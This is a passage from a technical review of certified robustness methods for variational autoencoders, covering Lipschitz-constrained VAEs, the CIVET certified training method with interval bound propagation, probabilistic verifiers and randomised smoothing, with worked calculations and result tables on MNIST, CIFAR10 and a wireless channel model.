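Barrett and colleagues compute margins with r = 8 and π = 0.5 in their experiments, mostly on MNIST. A distance of 8 on a 784-pixel image corresponds to changing every pixel by 0.29 or flipping 64 pixels from black to white.

For scale, an entirely black image lies an ℓ2 distance of about 9.4 from a typical MNIST digit, and a uniform dark grey image at the average brightness lies about 8.6 away. Both distances follow from the mean and standard deviation of the training pixels, which are 0.1307 and 0.3081 according to a course forum thread, *MNIST mean and std*. For the black image, the average squared pixel value is 0.1307² + 0.3081² = 0.112, which adds up to 87.8 over 784 pixels and gives a distance of √87.8 ≈ 9.4.

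A tolerance of 8 is thus 85% of the distance between an average digit and a blank image. For thin digits such as a 1, which have fewer white pixels than average, a blank output would probably count as acceptable. The certificate rules out some gross failures, but its tolerance is loose enough for one digit to turn into another.

A stricter tolerance shrinks the margin roughly in proportion. At r = 4, which Camuto and colleagues used in one experiment, the Markov margin in the example falls from 0.22 to 0.11.

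The certified perturbations are small too. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.22 changes each pixel by 0.008, or about two of 256 grey levels. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that the smallest perturbations its attacks needed to fool an ordinary MNIST classifier had an average ℓ2 norm of about 1.0.

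### Training with a fixed Lipschitz constant

As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, multiplying the layers' constants usually greatly overestimates the Lipschitz constant of a network trained in the ordinary way. A better estimate would not be enough, because ordinary training does nothing to make the network's margins large. The usual solution is to build a limit on the Lipschitz constant into every layer, so that training only searches among networks that satisfy it.

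Barrett and colleagues use the method from *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018). A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple non-linear function. The Lipschitz constant of the matrix step is the matrix's largest singular value, where the singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Anil and colleagues make all the singular values equal to 1. Such a matrix is orthonormal and, if it is square, preserves every length. Dividing the matrix by its largest singular value would also give a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it would usually shrink the other directions, and over several layers the network would become much flatter than its limit allows.

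Björck orthonormalisation, an algorithm from 1971, finds the orthonormal matrix closest to a given matrix W. The version that Barrett and colleagues use repeats one step:

W ← W·(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

Each step changes a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 over four steps. The singular values are certain to converge to 1 if they are all positive and below √2, and scaling the matrix down beforehand can ensure the upper limit. Each step uses ordinary matrix arithmetic, so gradients pass through it and the usual training methods still work.

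The repetitions take a lot of computation, so Barrett and colleagues use three per pass for most of training and 50 during final fine-tuning. Stopping early wouldn't invalidate the certificate, because singular values that start at or below 1 approach 1 from below. An unfinished matrix therefore shrinks some distances more than necessary but never increases any.

The choice of non-linear function also matters. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but it erases the differences between negative inputs. Anil and colleagues prove that if a single-output network combines ReLU with matrices of this kind and has slope 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, so it cannot represent even the absolute value function. They found a milder form of the problem in practice, where ReLU networks they trained on MNIST with a limit of 10 reached a slope of only about 8.

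Their replacement, GroupSort, divides the values in a layer into small groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, the values (3, −1, 0.5, 2) become (−1, 3, 0.5, 2). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the vector's length, but it is nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input. GroupSort can also imitate ReLU, because if one member of a pair is always zero, the larger of the two is what ReLU would return for the other member.

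These pieces produce a network with Lipschitz constant 1. To obtain a constant M with L layers, Barrett and colleagues multiply each layer's output by M^(1/L), which is about 1.71 for three layers and M = 5.

The certificate does not account for their final layers, which depart from this recipe. The decoder ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 so that the outputs are valid pixel values. The slope of a sigmoid is at most ¼, so a decoder with a nominal constant of 5 has a true constant of at most 1.25. Using a = 1.25 in the Markov formula raises the margin in the example from 0.22 to 0.90 without changing the network. The standard deviation network also ends in a sigmoid, so c is too large by the same factor.

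Barrett and colleagues trained only fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and they did so on a 2017 laptop. Image models more often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) shows how to make convolutional layers orthogonal, and *Orthogonium* (2026) is a software library of ready-made layers of both types. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz-based certification to classifiers with billions of parameters.

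Work on Lipschitz-constrained VAEs has remained small in scale. Xu and colleagues trained a convolutional Lipschitz VAE on CIFAR10 as a baseline for their own method, which does not use Lipschitz constraints. Training took 73 minutes, compared with 45 for a standard VAE.

### The certified VAEs under attack

In the experiments, μ, σ and the decoder were separate three-layer networks with 512 units in each hidden layer, and the code usually had ten dimensions. Barrett and colleagues estimated margins using the attack procedure from Camuto and colleagues.

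On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, every estimated margin was larger than the certified one. An estimate clearly below the certified margin would have meant there was a mistake in the proof or the code, because the attack would have broken the guarantee. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are often loose, and suggest that this may be unavoidable when a guarantee is fixed before training. However, the corrections to the variances and the sigmoid suggest that much of the looseness can be removed.

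They tested the global margin on MNIST with Lipschitz constants of 5, 7, 10 and 12 and with ‖σ‖ between 0.06 and 0.25. If a and b both equal M and ‖σ‖ is 0.13, the published formula gives these values:

| M | Certified margin |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.03 |

The margin falls roughly with the square of M, since M limits both the encoder and the decoder. At M = 12 and ‖σ‖ = 0.25, the formula gives no certified margin, although Barrett and colleagues describe the bounds in their plots as strictly positive.

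The estimated margins also grew as M fell, while ‖σ‖ had little effect on them. The Lipschitz VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE at every constant tested. In a latent space attack meant to turn a 7 into a 2, the Lipschitz VAE with constants of 5 resisted better than the standard one at equal perturbation sizes, though larger perturbations had some success against both.

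This comparison relies on attacks, which vanishing gradients can weaken, making a model look more robust than it is. This seems less likely to happen with the Lipschitz VAEs than with most defences, because orthonormal matrices and GroupSort largely preserve the gradient's length, though the final sigmoid could still shrink it.

Among the trained VAEs, those with larger estimated robustness margins had lower reconstruction log-likelihoods. Barrett and colleagues put the useful range of Lipschitz constants at about 5 to 10, because smaller constants harmed reconstruction too much and larger ones left the VAEs about as easy to attack as standard VAEs.

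The lower end of this range restricts which guarantees a designer can ask for. For a margin of 0.2 at the stricter tolerance r = 4, with π = 0.5 and very little noise, the published formula limits the constants to at most about 3.8, which is too low for good reconstruction. Allowing for the decoder's sigmoid raises the limit to about 7.5, well inside the useful range.

The constraint also changes how the VAE arranges its codes. In a standard VAE, the code distributions for different images lie close together and roughly cover the standard Gaussian p(z). Barrett and colleagues trained VAEs with two-dimensional codes, plotted the codes, and found that the Lipschitz VAEs spread theirs much more widely.

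A VAE with Lipschitz constraints may have to spread out its latent codes to tell images apart. A decoder with Lipschitz constant 5 can produce two outputs 9 apart only from codes that are at least 1.8 apart, so representing many distinct images takes a lot of latent space. The KL penalty discourages this spreading, but the reconstruction term usually outweighs it.

Spreading the codes out does not affect the certificate, but it makes the VAE a worse generative model. To generate a new image, one normally draws a code from p(z) and decodes it. If most training codes lie elsewhere, the decoder has been trained on few codes like the one drawn. The code distributions of different images may also stop overlapping. The code space then becomes much like a look-up table, and points between the codes of two images no longer correspond to anything meaningful.

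The remedy was to train with a larger β, which pulled the codes back towards p(z). If σ is fixed, the certified margin does not depend on β, unlike Camuto and colleagues' bound.

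## Training against the worst case over a region of code space

Barrett and colleagues' guarantee covers every possible input, but it requires special layers and limits the VAE's slope everywhere. Certified training instead keeps ordinary layers. At each step, it calculates an upper bound on the worst-case error around a training image, then adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. The method is well established for classifiers, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identifies interval bound propagation (IBP) as the core of all the recent leading versions. For a VAE, the bound must also account for the randomness of the code.

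### Why a guarantee cannot cover every draw

Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, proposed a requirement that treats the input and the noise differently. For every input x in a chosen set,

P[c·f(x, z) + d ≥ 0] ≤ 1 − π

where f is the network, z is Gaussian noise, and the numbers c and d define a failure, such as a pixel brighter than some limit. The property has to hold for the worst input, but only with high probability over the noise.

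Requiring it for every draw would be hopeless because Gaussian noise is unbounded. As long as σ is above zero in every coordinate, any image can receive any code, however unlikely. An image of a 7 could receive a code typical of a 2, so a guarantee for every draw would require every code to decode to an image acceptable as both a 7 and a 2.

To bound the probability of failure, Dvijotham and colleagues choose a box of noise values. Inside the box, they replace c·f(x, z) + d with an upper bound that is linear in z and holds for all the inputs at once. A linear function of Gaussian noise is itself Gaussian, so the probability that it exceeds zero is easy to calculate. Noise outside the box counts as a failure:

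P[failure] ≤ P[linear bound ≥ 0] + P[z outside the box]

Gradient descent can then search for the box and the linear bound that give the lowest total.

They tested this only on a neural process, a network that predicts an unknown function from a few known points and a random code. The decoder had three hidden layers of 64 units, and they proved upper and lower bounds on its predictions, each holding with 99% probability. They mention VAEs as an application, but their algorithm assumes that the noise has a fixed distribution and enters at the first layer. In an attacked VAE, the noise enters halfway through, and the attacker can change the distribution of the code.

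### The functional Lagrangian

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, developed a more general verifier that can handle random layers anywhere in a network and a whole set of input distributions. The exact problem is to find the worst output distribution, given that each layer's distribution must follow from the previous one. Berrada and colleagues drop these constraints and add a penalty for violating them. In ordinary Lagrangian duality, the penalty is the violation multiplied by a fixed weight. Here, each layer has a function that sets a separate weight for every value its output could take.

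Without the constraints, the problem splits into one small maximisation per layer. Any choice of Lagrange multiplier functions gives a valid upper bound. For properties that are averages, some choice gives the exact answer, but finding it is intractable in general. In practice, Berrada and colleagues use simple functions, such as linear ones, and improve them by gradient descent.

They illustrate the method by bounding the average of e^(−X), where X follows a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, truncated to the range from 0 to 1. Assuming the worst value, X = 0, gives an upper bound of 1. They report that a linear Lagrange multiplier lowers it to 0.37, but this cannot be right, because the true average is 0.61. The calculation takes the mean of X to be 1, but truncating the Gaussian lowers the mean to 0.54. With the correct mean, the same method gives a valid bound of 0.66. The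 error affects only the illustration.

The experiments covered Bayesian networks (whose weights are random), dropout networks (which switch off units at random), and an ordinary image classifier with noisy inputs. On one Bayesian network trained on MNIST, the verifier certified 74.6% of images, compared with 60.2% for an older method.

A VAE appears only in an appendix, in an example of a property one could verify. Applying the method to a VAE would take an extra step, because the theory requires every random quantity to have a limited range. For the Bayesian networks, Berrada and colleagues cut off each Gaussian at three standard deviations. Doing the same to each coordinate of a 32-coordinate code would remove about 8% of the total probability, and a guarantee for the original VAE would have to account for that 8%.

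*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) bounded the error of a real VAE's decoder over a region around the mean code. It used a relaxation that is tighter than IBP but requires more computation. The upper bound closely matched the worst errors that attacks found, even though the decoder had not been trained with verification in mind. The result does not cover the encoder or the latent noise.

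### From an attacked image to a box of codes

Xu and colleagues' method, CIVET (Certified Interval Variational Autoencoder Training), covers the whole path from the attacked image to the reconstruction. It has three steps:

1. IBP pushes the box of allowed images through the encoder. This gives an interval for each coordinate of μ and σ.
2. From these intervals, CIVET calculates a box in code space that holds at least 1 − δ of the probability under every Gaussian the attacker could cause. Xu and colleagues call such a region a support set.
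3. IBP pushes this box through the decoder, which gives an upper limit on the error.

IBP takes little enough compute to run at every training step. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b, the new box has centre W·(old centre) + b and half-widths |W|·(old half-widths), where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. Gradients pass through these operations, so training can adjust the encoder and the decoder together.

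Let t be the decoder's largest error on any code in the box. For any perturbation within the budget, the code of the perturbed image lands in the box with probability at least 1 − δ, so the VAE's error is at most t with at least that probability. IBP may overestimate t, which weakens the guarantee but does not invalidate it.

The argument requires no assumption about the decoder's slope, and it would work for any shape of region and any code distribution. The region could also be in one of the decoder's hidden layers. Xu and colleagues choose the code layer because its distribution is a known Gaussian, whose probabilities are easy to calculate.

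In their image experiments, the error is the mean squared difference between the reconstruction and the original image, so it includes the VAE's ordinary reconstruction error, whereas (r, π)-robustness depends only on how far the reconstruction moves.

Xu and colleagues describe CIVET as the first certified training method for VAEs without Lipschitz constraints or a fixed σ, but *Provably robust deep generative models* (Condessa and Kolter, 2020), which they do not cite, presents an earlier one. It uses IBP to bound the evidence lower bound, the VAE's usual training objective, under every perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget. The method first draws the noise η, then calculates an interval of codes for that draw. If μ lies between 0 and 1 and σ between 1 and 2, a draw of η = 1 gives codes between 1 and 3.

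These intervals are much narrower than a box that has to hold 95% of all draws. But Condessa and Kolter bound an average over the noise, which they have to estimate by sampling, and a bound on an average constrains individual reconstructions less. If the average error is at most e, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the error stays below 20e with 95% probability.

### How large the box has to be

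Suppose the code has one coordinate, with μ between 0 and 1 and σ between 1 and 2. CIVET extends the interval for μ by the same length ζ at both ends, and looks for the smallest ζ for which the extended interval contains at least 95% of the probability under every Gaussian with μ and σ in these ranges.

It only has to check one Gaussian. If an interval contains the mean, a larger σ always puts more probability outside it, so the worst σ is 2. The worst means are 0 and 1, because moving the mean away from the middle loses more probability at the nearer edge than it gains at the farther one. By symmetry, the two are equally bad. The condition is therefore

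Φ(ζ/2) − Φ(−(1 + ζ)/2) ≥ 0.95

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below x. The left side rises with ζ, so a binary search finds the answer. Xu and colleagues give ζ = 3.54 and a support set from −3.54 to 4.54. This is correct: Φ(1.77) is 0.9616 and Φ(−2.27) is 0.0116, a difference of 0.950.

With a single coordinate, the method's guarantee can be tight. In the one-pixel toy VAE with σ = 0.1 and a decoder that doubles the code, an input of 0.5 and a budget of 0.1 put μ between 0.4 and 0.6. The box then runs from 0.235 to 0.765, which guarantees that the reconstruction stays within 0.53 of the mean reconstruction with at least 95% probability. The worst attack, which moves μ to 0.4 or 0.6, lowers that probability to exactly 95%.

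A real code has many coordinates, and all of them have to fall inside the box at once. Their noise is independent, so Xu and colleagues require a probability of (1 − δ)^(1/d) in each of the d coordinates. For 32 coordinates and a total of 95%, that is 0.9984 each. The box then has to extend about 3.2σ either side of the mean, even if there is no attack:

| Code coordinates | Probability needed in each | Half-width of the box without an attack |
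|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9500 | 1.96σ |
| 10 | 0.9949 | 2.80σ |
| 32 | 0.9984 | 3.16σ |
| 64 | 0.9992 | 3.35σ |

The corners of the box are a bigger problem than its extra width. At a corner, all 32 coordinates of the code are extreme at once, which practically never happens, but the bound on the decoder's worst error has to allow for it. If σ = 1 and one unit of the decoder adds up the 32 coordinates, the box allows the sum to vary by 101 in either direction, but 95% of the sums lie within 11 of the mean. The bound is therefore about nine times too wide after one layer. None of this looseness comes from IBP, which is exact for a single sum. The method of Dvijotham and colleagues would avoid it by calculating the Gaussian probability of the sum directly.

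### Training on several boxes

The obvious way to train for a 95% guarantee is to minimise the error bound on the 95% box. Xu and colleagues found that it worked better to use three boxes, which hold 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability. If E₆₅, E₈₀ and E₉₅ are the error bounds on these boxes, the loss is

0.65·E₆₅ + 0.15·E₈₀ + 0.15·E₉₅

Each weight after the first is the probability that a code falls inside that box but outside the next smaller one, much as in numerical integration. The loss is roughly a bound on the average error, leaving out the 5% of codes that may fall outside the largest box. The certificate still uses only the 95% box.

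Xu and colleagues give the largest box a small weight because the outer part of a Gaussian contains little probability. Extending an interval from three standard deviations to four makes it a third longer but adds only about 0.26 percentage points of probability. IBP also becomes less accurate on larger boxes. A loss dominated by the largest box would therefore mostly penalise errors that are unlikely or do not exist.

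On CIFAR10 with a budget of 8/255, training on the 95% box alone gave a clean error of 0.0075 and a certified error of 0.0219. Training on three boxes reduced these to 0.0062 and 0.0153. The certificate improved even though training put less weight on the box used for certification, perhaps because the largest box gives too pessimistic a signal for the network to learn well.

In tests on FIRE, the wireless model, adding more boxes or spacing them further apart kept improving performance on clean data, but certified performance fell beyond some point. Xu and colleagues suspect this happens because the smallest box then holds too little of the probability.

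The first 250 training batches use the ordinary VAE loss. Over the next 250, the perturbation budget grows from zero. After that, every step uses the sum of the ordinary loss and the CIVET loss.

### Results on images

For the main image experiments, Xu and colleagues used encoders and decoders that each had three convolutional layers and one linear layer. The codes had 32 coordinates for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR10. They compared CIVET with standard training and with adversarial training, which adds images attacked with ten gradient steps. Each certificate holds with 95% probability over the noise, and the ℓ∞ budget was the same in training and testing. All figures are mean squared errors averaged over 10,000 test images.

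| Data and budget | Training | Clean | Latent space attack | Maximum damage attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0652 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0093 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0065 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0764 | 0.0922 | 0.1884 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0154 | 0.0386 | 0.0972 |
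| | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0163 | 0.0261 | 0.0274 |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0216 | 0.0188 | 0.0340 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0041 | 0.0068 | 0.0049 | 0.0167 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0053 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0562 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0093 | 0.0760 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0087 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, CIVET lowers the certified error by a factor of 16 compared with standard training and 7 compared with adversarial training. (The running text misprints the certified error for standard training as 0.01426, which would make the improvement over it look ten times smaller.) A black image has an average squared error of about 0.112 on MNIST, so the certificate for standard training does not rule out reconstructions worse than a blank image. CIVET's bound is 8% of the black image's error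 at a budget of 0.1 and 24% at 0.3.

CIVET's certified bounds are also close to the results of actual attacks. On MNIST at 0.1, the bound and the attack result differ by a factor of six under adversarial training, but by only 14% under CIVET. This small gap limits both how much the attack could have missed and how loose the bound could be. On CIFAR10 at 2/255, CIVET's gap is 2%.

This is surprisingly tight for a method that has to allow for every corner of a 64-dimensional box. On CIFAR10 at 2/255, the attack and the box together add only 0.0006 to the clean error. The trained decoder must therefore respond very little to latent noise of the size the encoder produces. This may be because the encoder has learned to add less noise, since a smaller σ means a smaller box. Xu and colleagues do not report σ, so we cannot tell from their results whether this happened.

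Compared with standard training, training against the worst case raises the reconstruction error on clean images by 17% on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 and by 35% at 0.3. On CIFAR10, the error rises by 20% at 2/255 and by 51% at 8/255.

In three cells of the table, adversarial training resists an attack better than CIVET does. Xu and colleagues attribute such cases to CIVET's higher clean error. But an attacker can use whichever attack works better, and CIVET has a lower error under the stronger attack in all four settings. On CIFAR10 at 8/255, for instance, that error is 0.0124 for CIVET and 0.0173 for adversarial training. On the adversarially trained CIFAR10 models, the maximum damage attack did less damage than the latent space attack, even though it is designed to maximize the output error directly, so it evidently did not find the worst perturbations there.

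### Comparison with Lipschitz VAEs

For MNIST, Xu and colleagues used Barrett and colleagues' fully connected architecture, with ten code coordinates. For CIFAR10, they used their own convolutional architecture. The Lipschitz VAEs had GroupSort units and a fixed σ, while the CIVET models had ReLU units.

| Data and budget | Training | Clean | Latent space attack | Maximum damage attack | Certified |
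|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Lipschitz | 0.0049 | 0.0168 | 0.0211 | 0.0253 |
| | CIVET | 0.0038 | 0.0114 | 0.0197 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Lipschitz | 0.0064 | 0.0366 | 0.0409 | 0.0486 |
| | CIVET | 0.0043 | 0.0412 | 0.0359 | 0.0507 |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Lipschitz | 0.0083 | 0.0089 | 0.0096 | 0.0105 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0053 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Lipschitz | 0.0112 | 0.0178 | 0.0252 | 0.0267 |
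| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0087 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

CIVET is clearly better than the Lipschitz VAE on CIFAR10, where it roughly halves the certified error at both budgets and also reconstructs clean images better. On MNIST the certified errors are close. At a budget of 0.3, the Lipschitz VAE's certified error is slightly lower (0.0486 against 0.0507), but its clean error is about 1.5 times CIVET's. The architecture matters more than the training method here. At a budget of 0.1, CIVET's certified error is 0.0230 with the fully connected network and 0.0089 with the convolutional one.

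The comparison is between the two kinds of trained network, not the two kinds of proof. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.8, far larger than the margins of about 0.2 that Barrett and colleagues' formulas certify. The certified figures for the Lipschitz VAEs must therefore come from a verifier that examines each input separately. Xu and colleagues say their verifier was inspired by the functional Lagrangian and that they use IBP for bounding in both training and verification.

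Xu and colleagues do not state which Lipschitz constant they used, and a different one might have changed some of the closer results. *CTBench*, a benchmark of certified training for classifiers, shows that this problem is common. It tuned the competing methods systematically, and almost all of them improved on their published results, often by as much as a new algorithm typically gains over its predecessors.

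### A wireless model

FIRE predicts the radio channel to a phone from the channel in the other direction, so the phone doesn't have to measure it and report back. Xu and colleagues rebuilt its VAE, which has seven linear layers in both the encoder and the decoder and a 50-coordinate code. The data were 10,000 measurements collected by moving an antenna around a cluttered 10-by-7-metre space. The perturbation budget is a percentage of the average amplitude of the clean channel estimates.

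The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the predictions in decibels. Higher is better, and a 10 dB difference means a tenfold difference in squared error. RAFA is an attack that other researchers had carried out with real radio hardware.

| Budget | Training | Clean | RAFA attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Standard | 17.79 | 5.35 | 4.12 |
| | Adversarial | 17.81 | 7.18 | 6.89 |
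| | CIVET | 16.58 | 16.27 | 15.02 |
| 20% | Standard | 17.79 | 14.32 | 1.28 |
| | Adversarial | 17.40 | 15.24 | 4.69 |
| | CIVET | 16.34 | 15.98 | 14.61 |
| 25% | Standard | 17.79 | 10.16 | −2.35 |
| | Adversarial | 17.40 | 14.09 | 3.17 |
| | CIVET | 15.82 | 15.43 | 13.88 |

At a 25% budget, the bound for standard training allows an error 1.7 times as strong as the signal. CIVET guarantees that, with 95% probability, the error is at most about 4% of the signal's power. It lowers clean performance by about 2 dB, but according to Xu and colleagues, clean performance is still better than with traditional methods that don't use machine learning.

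The attack results for standard training are inconsistent. RAFA reduces the ratio to 5.35 dB at a 15% budget, but only to 14.32 dB at 20%. An attacker with a larger budget could reuse the smaller perturbation, so either the attack failed at the larger budgets or one of the figures is wrong. The certified figures fall steadily as the budget grows, as expected.

### Training time and limits

Training with CIVET takes much longer than with the alternatives. On CIFAR10, standard training took 45 minutes on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, adversarial training 68, Lipschitz training 73 and CIVET 296. On MNIST, CIVET took 93 minutes against 16 for standard training, and on FIRE 118 against 18.

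Xu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to passing three boxes through the decoder, but CIVET with a single box took 86 minutes to train on CIFAR10, 41 more than standard training. Even if three boxes tripled that extra time, the total would be only about 170 minutes, so something else must also slow training. The single-box version still had lower clean and certified errors than the Lipschitz VAE, so it is a reasonable compromise.

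Another variant lowers the error on clean images. It adapts SABR, a training method for classifiers that first finds an adversarial example and then bounds the error only in a small box around it. Training no longer covers the whole region that the attacker can reach, but the final certificate still does. In a preliminary test on CIFAR10 at 8/255, the clean error fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054, while the certified error barely changed, from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

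Xu and colleagues acknowledge three limits:

- CIVET uses only boxes as support sets. More flexible shapes, such as zonotopes (boxes sheared and stretched in several directions), might give tighter bounds.
- The calculation of the box assumes Gaussian codes, although the underlying argument does not.
- CIVET protects against an attacker who designs a separate perturbation for each input. RAFA uses one perturbation for all inputs, which is a weaker form of attack, so a guarantee tailored to it might cost less clean performance.

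No direct successor to CIVET seems to have appeared by late 2026, but two newer verifiers may offer ways to avoid relying on one large box. Both compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a network with Gaussian inputs violates a property. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits the problem into cases by whether particular units are positive or negative. In each case it bounds the network with linear functions, which make the probabilities easy to calculate for Gaussian inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) covers the input space with many small regions aligned with the Gaussian and adds up the probabilities of those it can prove safe.

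Either method could in principle verify a VAE's decoder for one known code distribution. To certify a VAE under attack, the method would have to cover every code distribution the attacker can cause. It would also have to be fast enough to run at every training step to replace IBP in training.

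## Adding noise at the representation and aggregating the outputs

Barrett and colleagues' margins and CIVET's bounds apply to a single random reconstruction and may fail for some draws of the noise. Randomised smoothing draws the noise many times and returns an aggregate of the outputs. This aggregate changes slowly with the input even if the network's own output changes sharply, so proving robustness doesn't require analysing the layers after the noise.

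### A majority vote under noise

Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier f and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f is most likely to choose for the noisy image. If that class has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The proof is the Neyman–Pearson argument that Camuto and colleagues later applied to codes. Cohen and colleagues also show that the formula is tight: for every perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same two probabilities changes its answer.

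In practice, the procedure estimates the winning class from 100 noisy copies of the image and replaces p₁ with the usual lower confidence bound, computed from 100,000 more. It uses one minus this bound as the upper bound on p₂, and abstains if the lower bound is ½ or less.

Sampling limits the radius as well. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on p₁ at 99.9% confidence is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly and certified 49% at radius 0.5. At radius 3, σ = 1 was the best choice, with 44% labelled correctly and 12% certified. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, while an ordinary prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

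A VAE also adds Gaussian noise, but it normally decodes a single draw. Suppose a classifier labels the VAE's reconstructions, and under attack 60% of the latent draws lead to the right label. A single draw would then give the wrong label 40% of the time, while a majority vote over 1,000 draws would be wrong about once in ten billion attempts. Camuto and colleagues' threshold of ½ is the probability each draw must exceed for a majority vote to be reliable, but a VAE doesn't normally take a vote.

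### Moving the noise into the network

The noise can be added at an inner layer instead of at the pixels. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced PixelDP, a defence that allows this. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics from a database. It requires that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the published result. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

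Let s be the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the noise and L the attack size that the designer has in mind. With the privacy settings in the paper's main experiments, the noise has standard deviation 2.54·s·L. The network averages each class's score over many draws, and its prediction is certified if

top average score > 7.39 × runner-up's average score + 0.186

With only two classes, and ignoring sampling error, PixelDP requires a top score above 0.903 to certify a shift of 0.39σ at the noise layer. Cohen and colleagues' later formula gives 1.30σ for the same score.

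Noise can be added at an inner layer because, by a theorem from differential privacy, any computation on a noisy result preserves the privacy guarantee. The layers after the noise can therefore be arbitrarily large and steep. The only condition is that no connection carries information about the image around the noise layer.

Lecuyer and colleagues have to hold s fixed during training. Otherwise the early layers learn to scale up their output until the noise no longer matters, and the guarantee disappears. Training also favours this scaling in a VAE's encoder, and the KL penalty does not limit the encoder's slope.

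For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues placed a small, ordinary (non-variational) autoencoder in front of Inception-v3, a large pretrained classifier, and added the noise after the autoencoder's first convolutional layer. They trained the autoencoder separately and then briefly fine-tuned the classifier on its outputs, which took much less computation than training the whole system from scratch. For L = 0.1, accuracy on clean images fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and 59% of images were correctly classified with a certificate for ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.09. This limit is very small, since changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.09 is enough to reach it.

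Like a VAE, PixelDP uses one noise draw per image in training. At prediction time it averages the outputs over many draws. On a CIFAR10 classifier, Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed about 300 draws for a certificate, which took 42 times as long as a single pass.

### From a radius in code space to a radius in pixels

The PixelDP paper recommends adding the noise early, because bounds on s get looser with every layer. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) instead builds the early layers so that the bound stays at 1. It splits a classifier into an encoder and a remainder, adds Gaussian noise to the encoder's output (the code), and takes the majority vote over the remainder's labels. Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives a radius R_code for shifts of the code.

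An attacker changes pixels, however. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant b, a perturbation of size ρ shifts the code by at most bρ, so the radius for the image is

R_image = R_code / b

With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9 as before, R_code is 0.64. For an encoder with b = 5, the image radius is only 0.13. (The theorem in the paper attaches the constant to the remainder of the classifier, but the proof correctly uses the encoder's.)

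Scaling up the code does not avoid this problem. An encoder with b = 5 is equivalent to one with b = 1 applied to the image multiplied by five. The codes lie further apart relative to the noise, which raises p₁, but each pixel perturbation also moves them five times as far.

The same division would give only a small certified radius for a typical VAE's own noise. The Lipschitz VAE in the earlier example had b = 5 and ten code coordinates with noise of about 0.032 each. Even if all 100,000 draws gave an acceptable output, the radius would be 3.8 × 0.032 / 5 ≈ 0.024. Barrett and colleagues' formula gave 0.22 for that VAE because it also uses the limit on the decoder's slope, which smoothing does not.

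Zeng and colleagues use orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort to keep b at 1. The encoder has to process each image only once, and only the remaining layers run on every noisy copy. This table gives their results on CIFAR10 with σ = 0.25:

| Share of the network made orthogonal | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 0.472 | 11.2 |
| 5/18 | 79.7% | 0.475 | 10.4 |
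| 9/18 | 77.6% | 0.444 | 7.9 |
| 13/18 | 71.3% | 0.387 | 6.1 |

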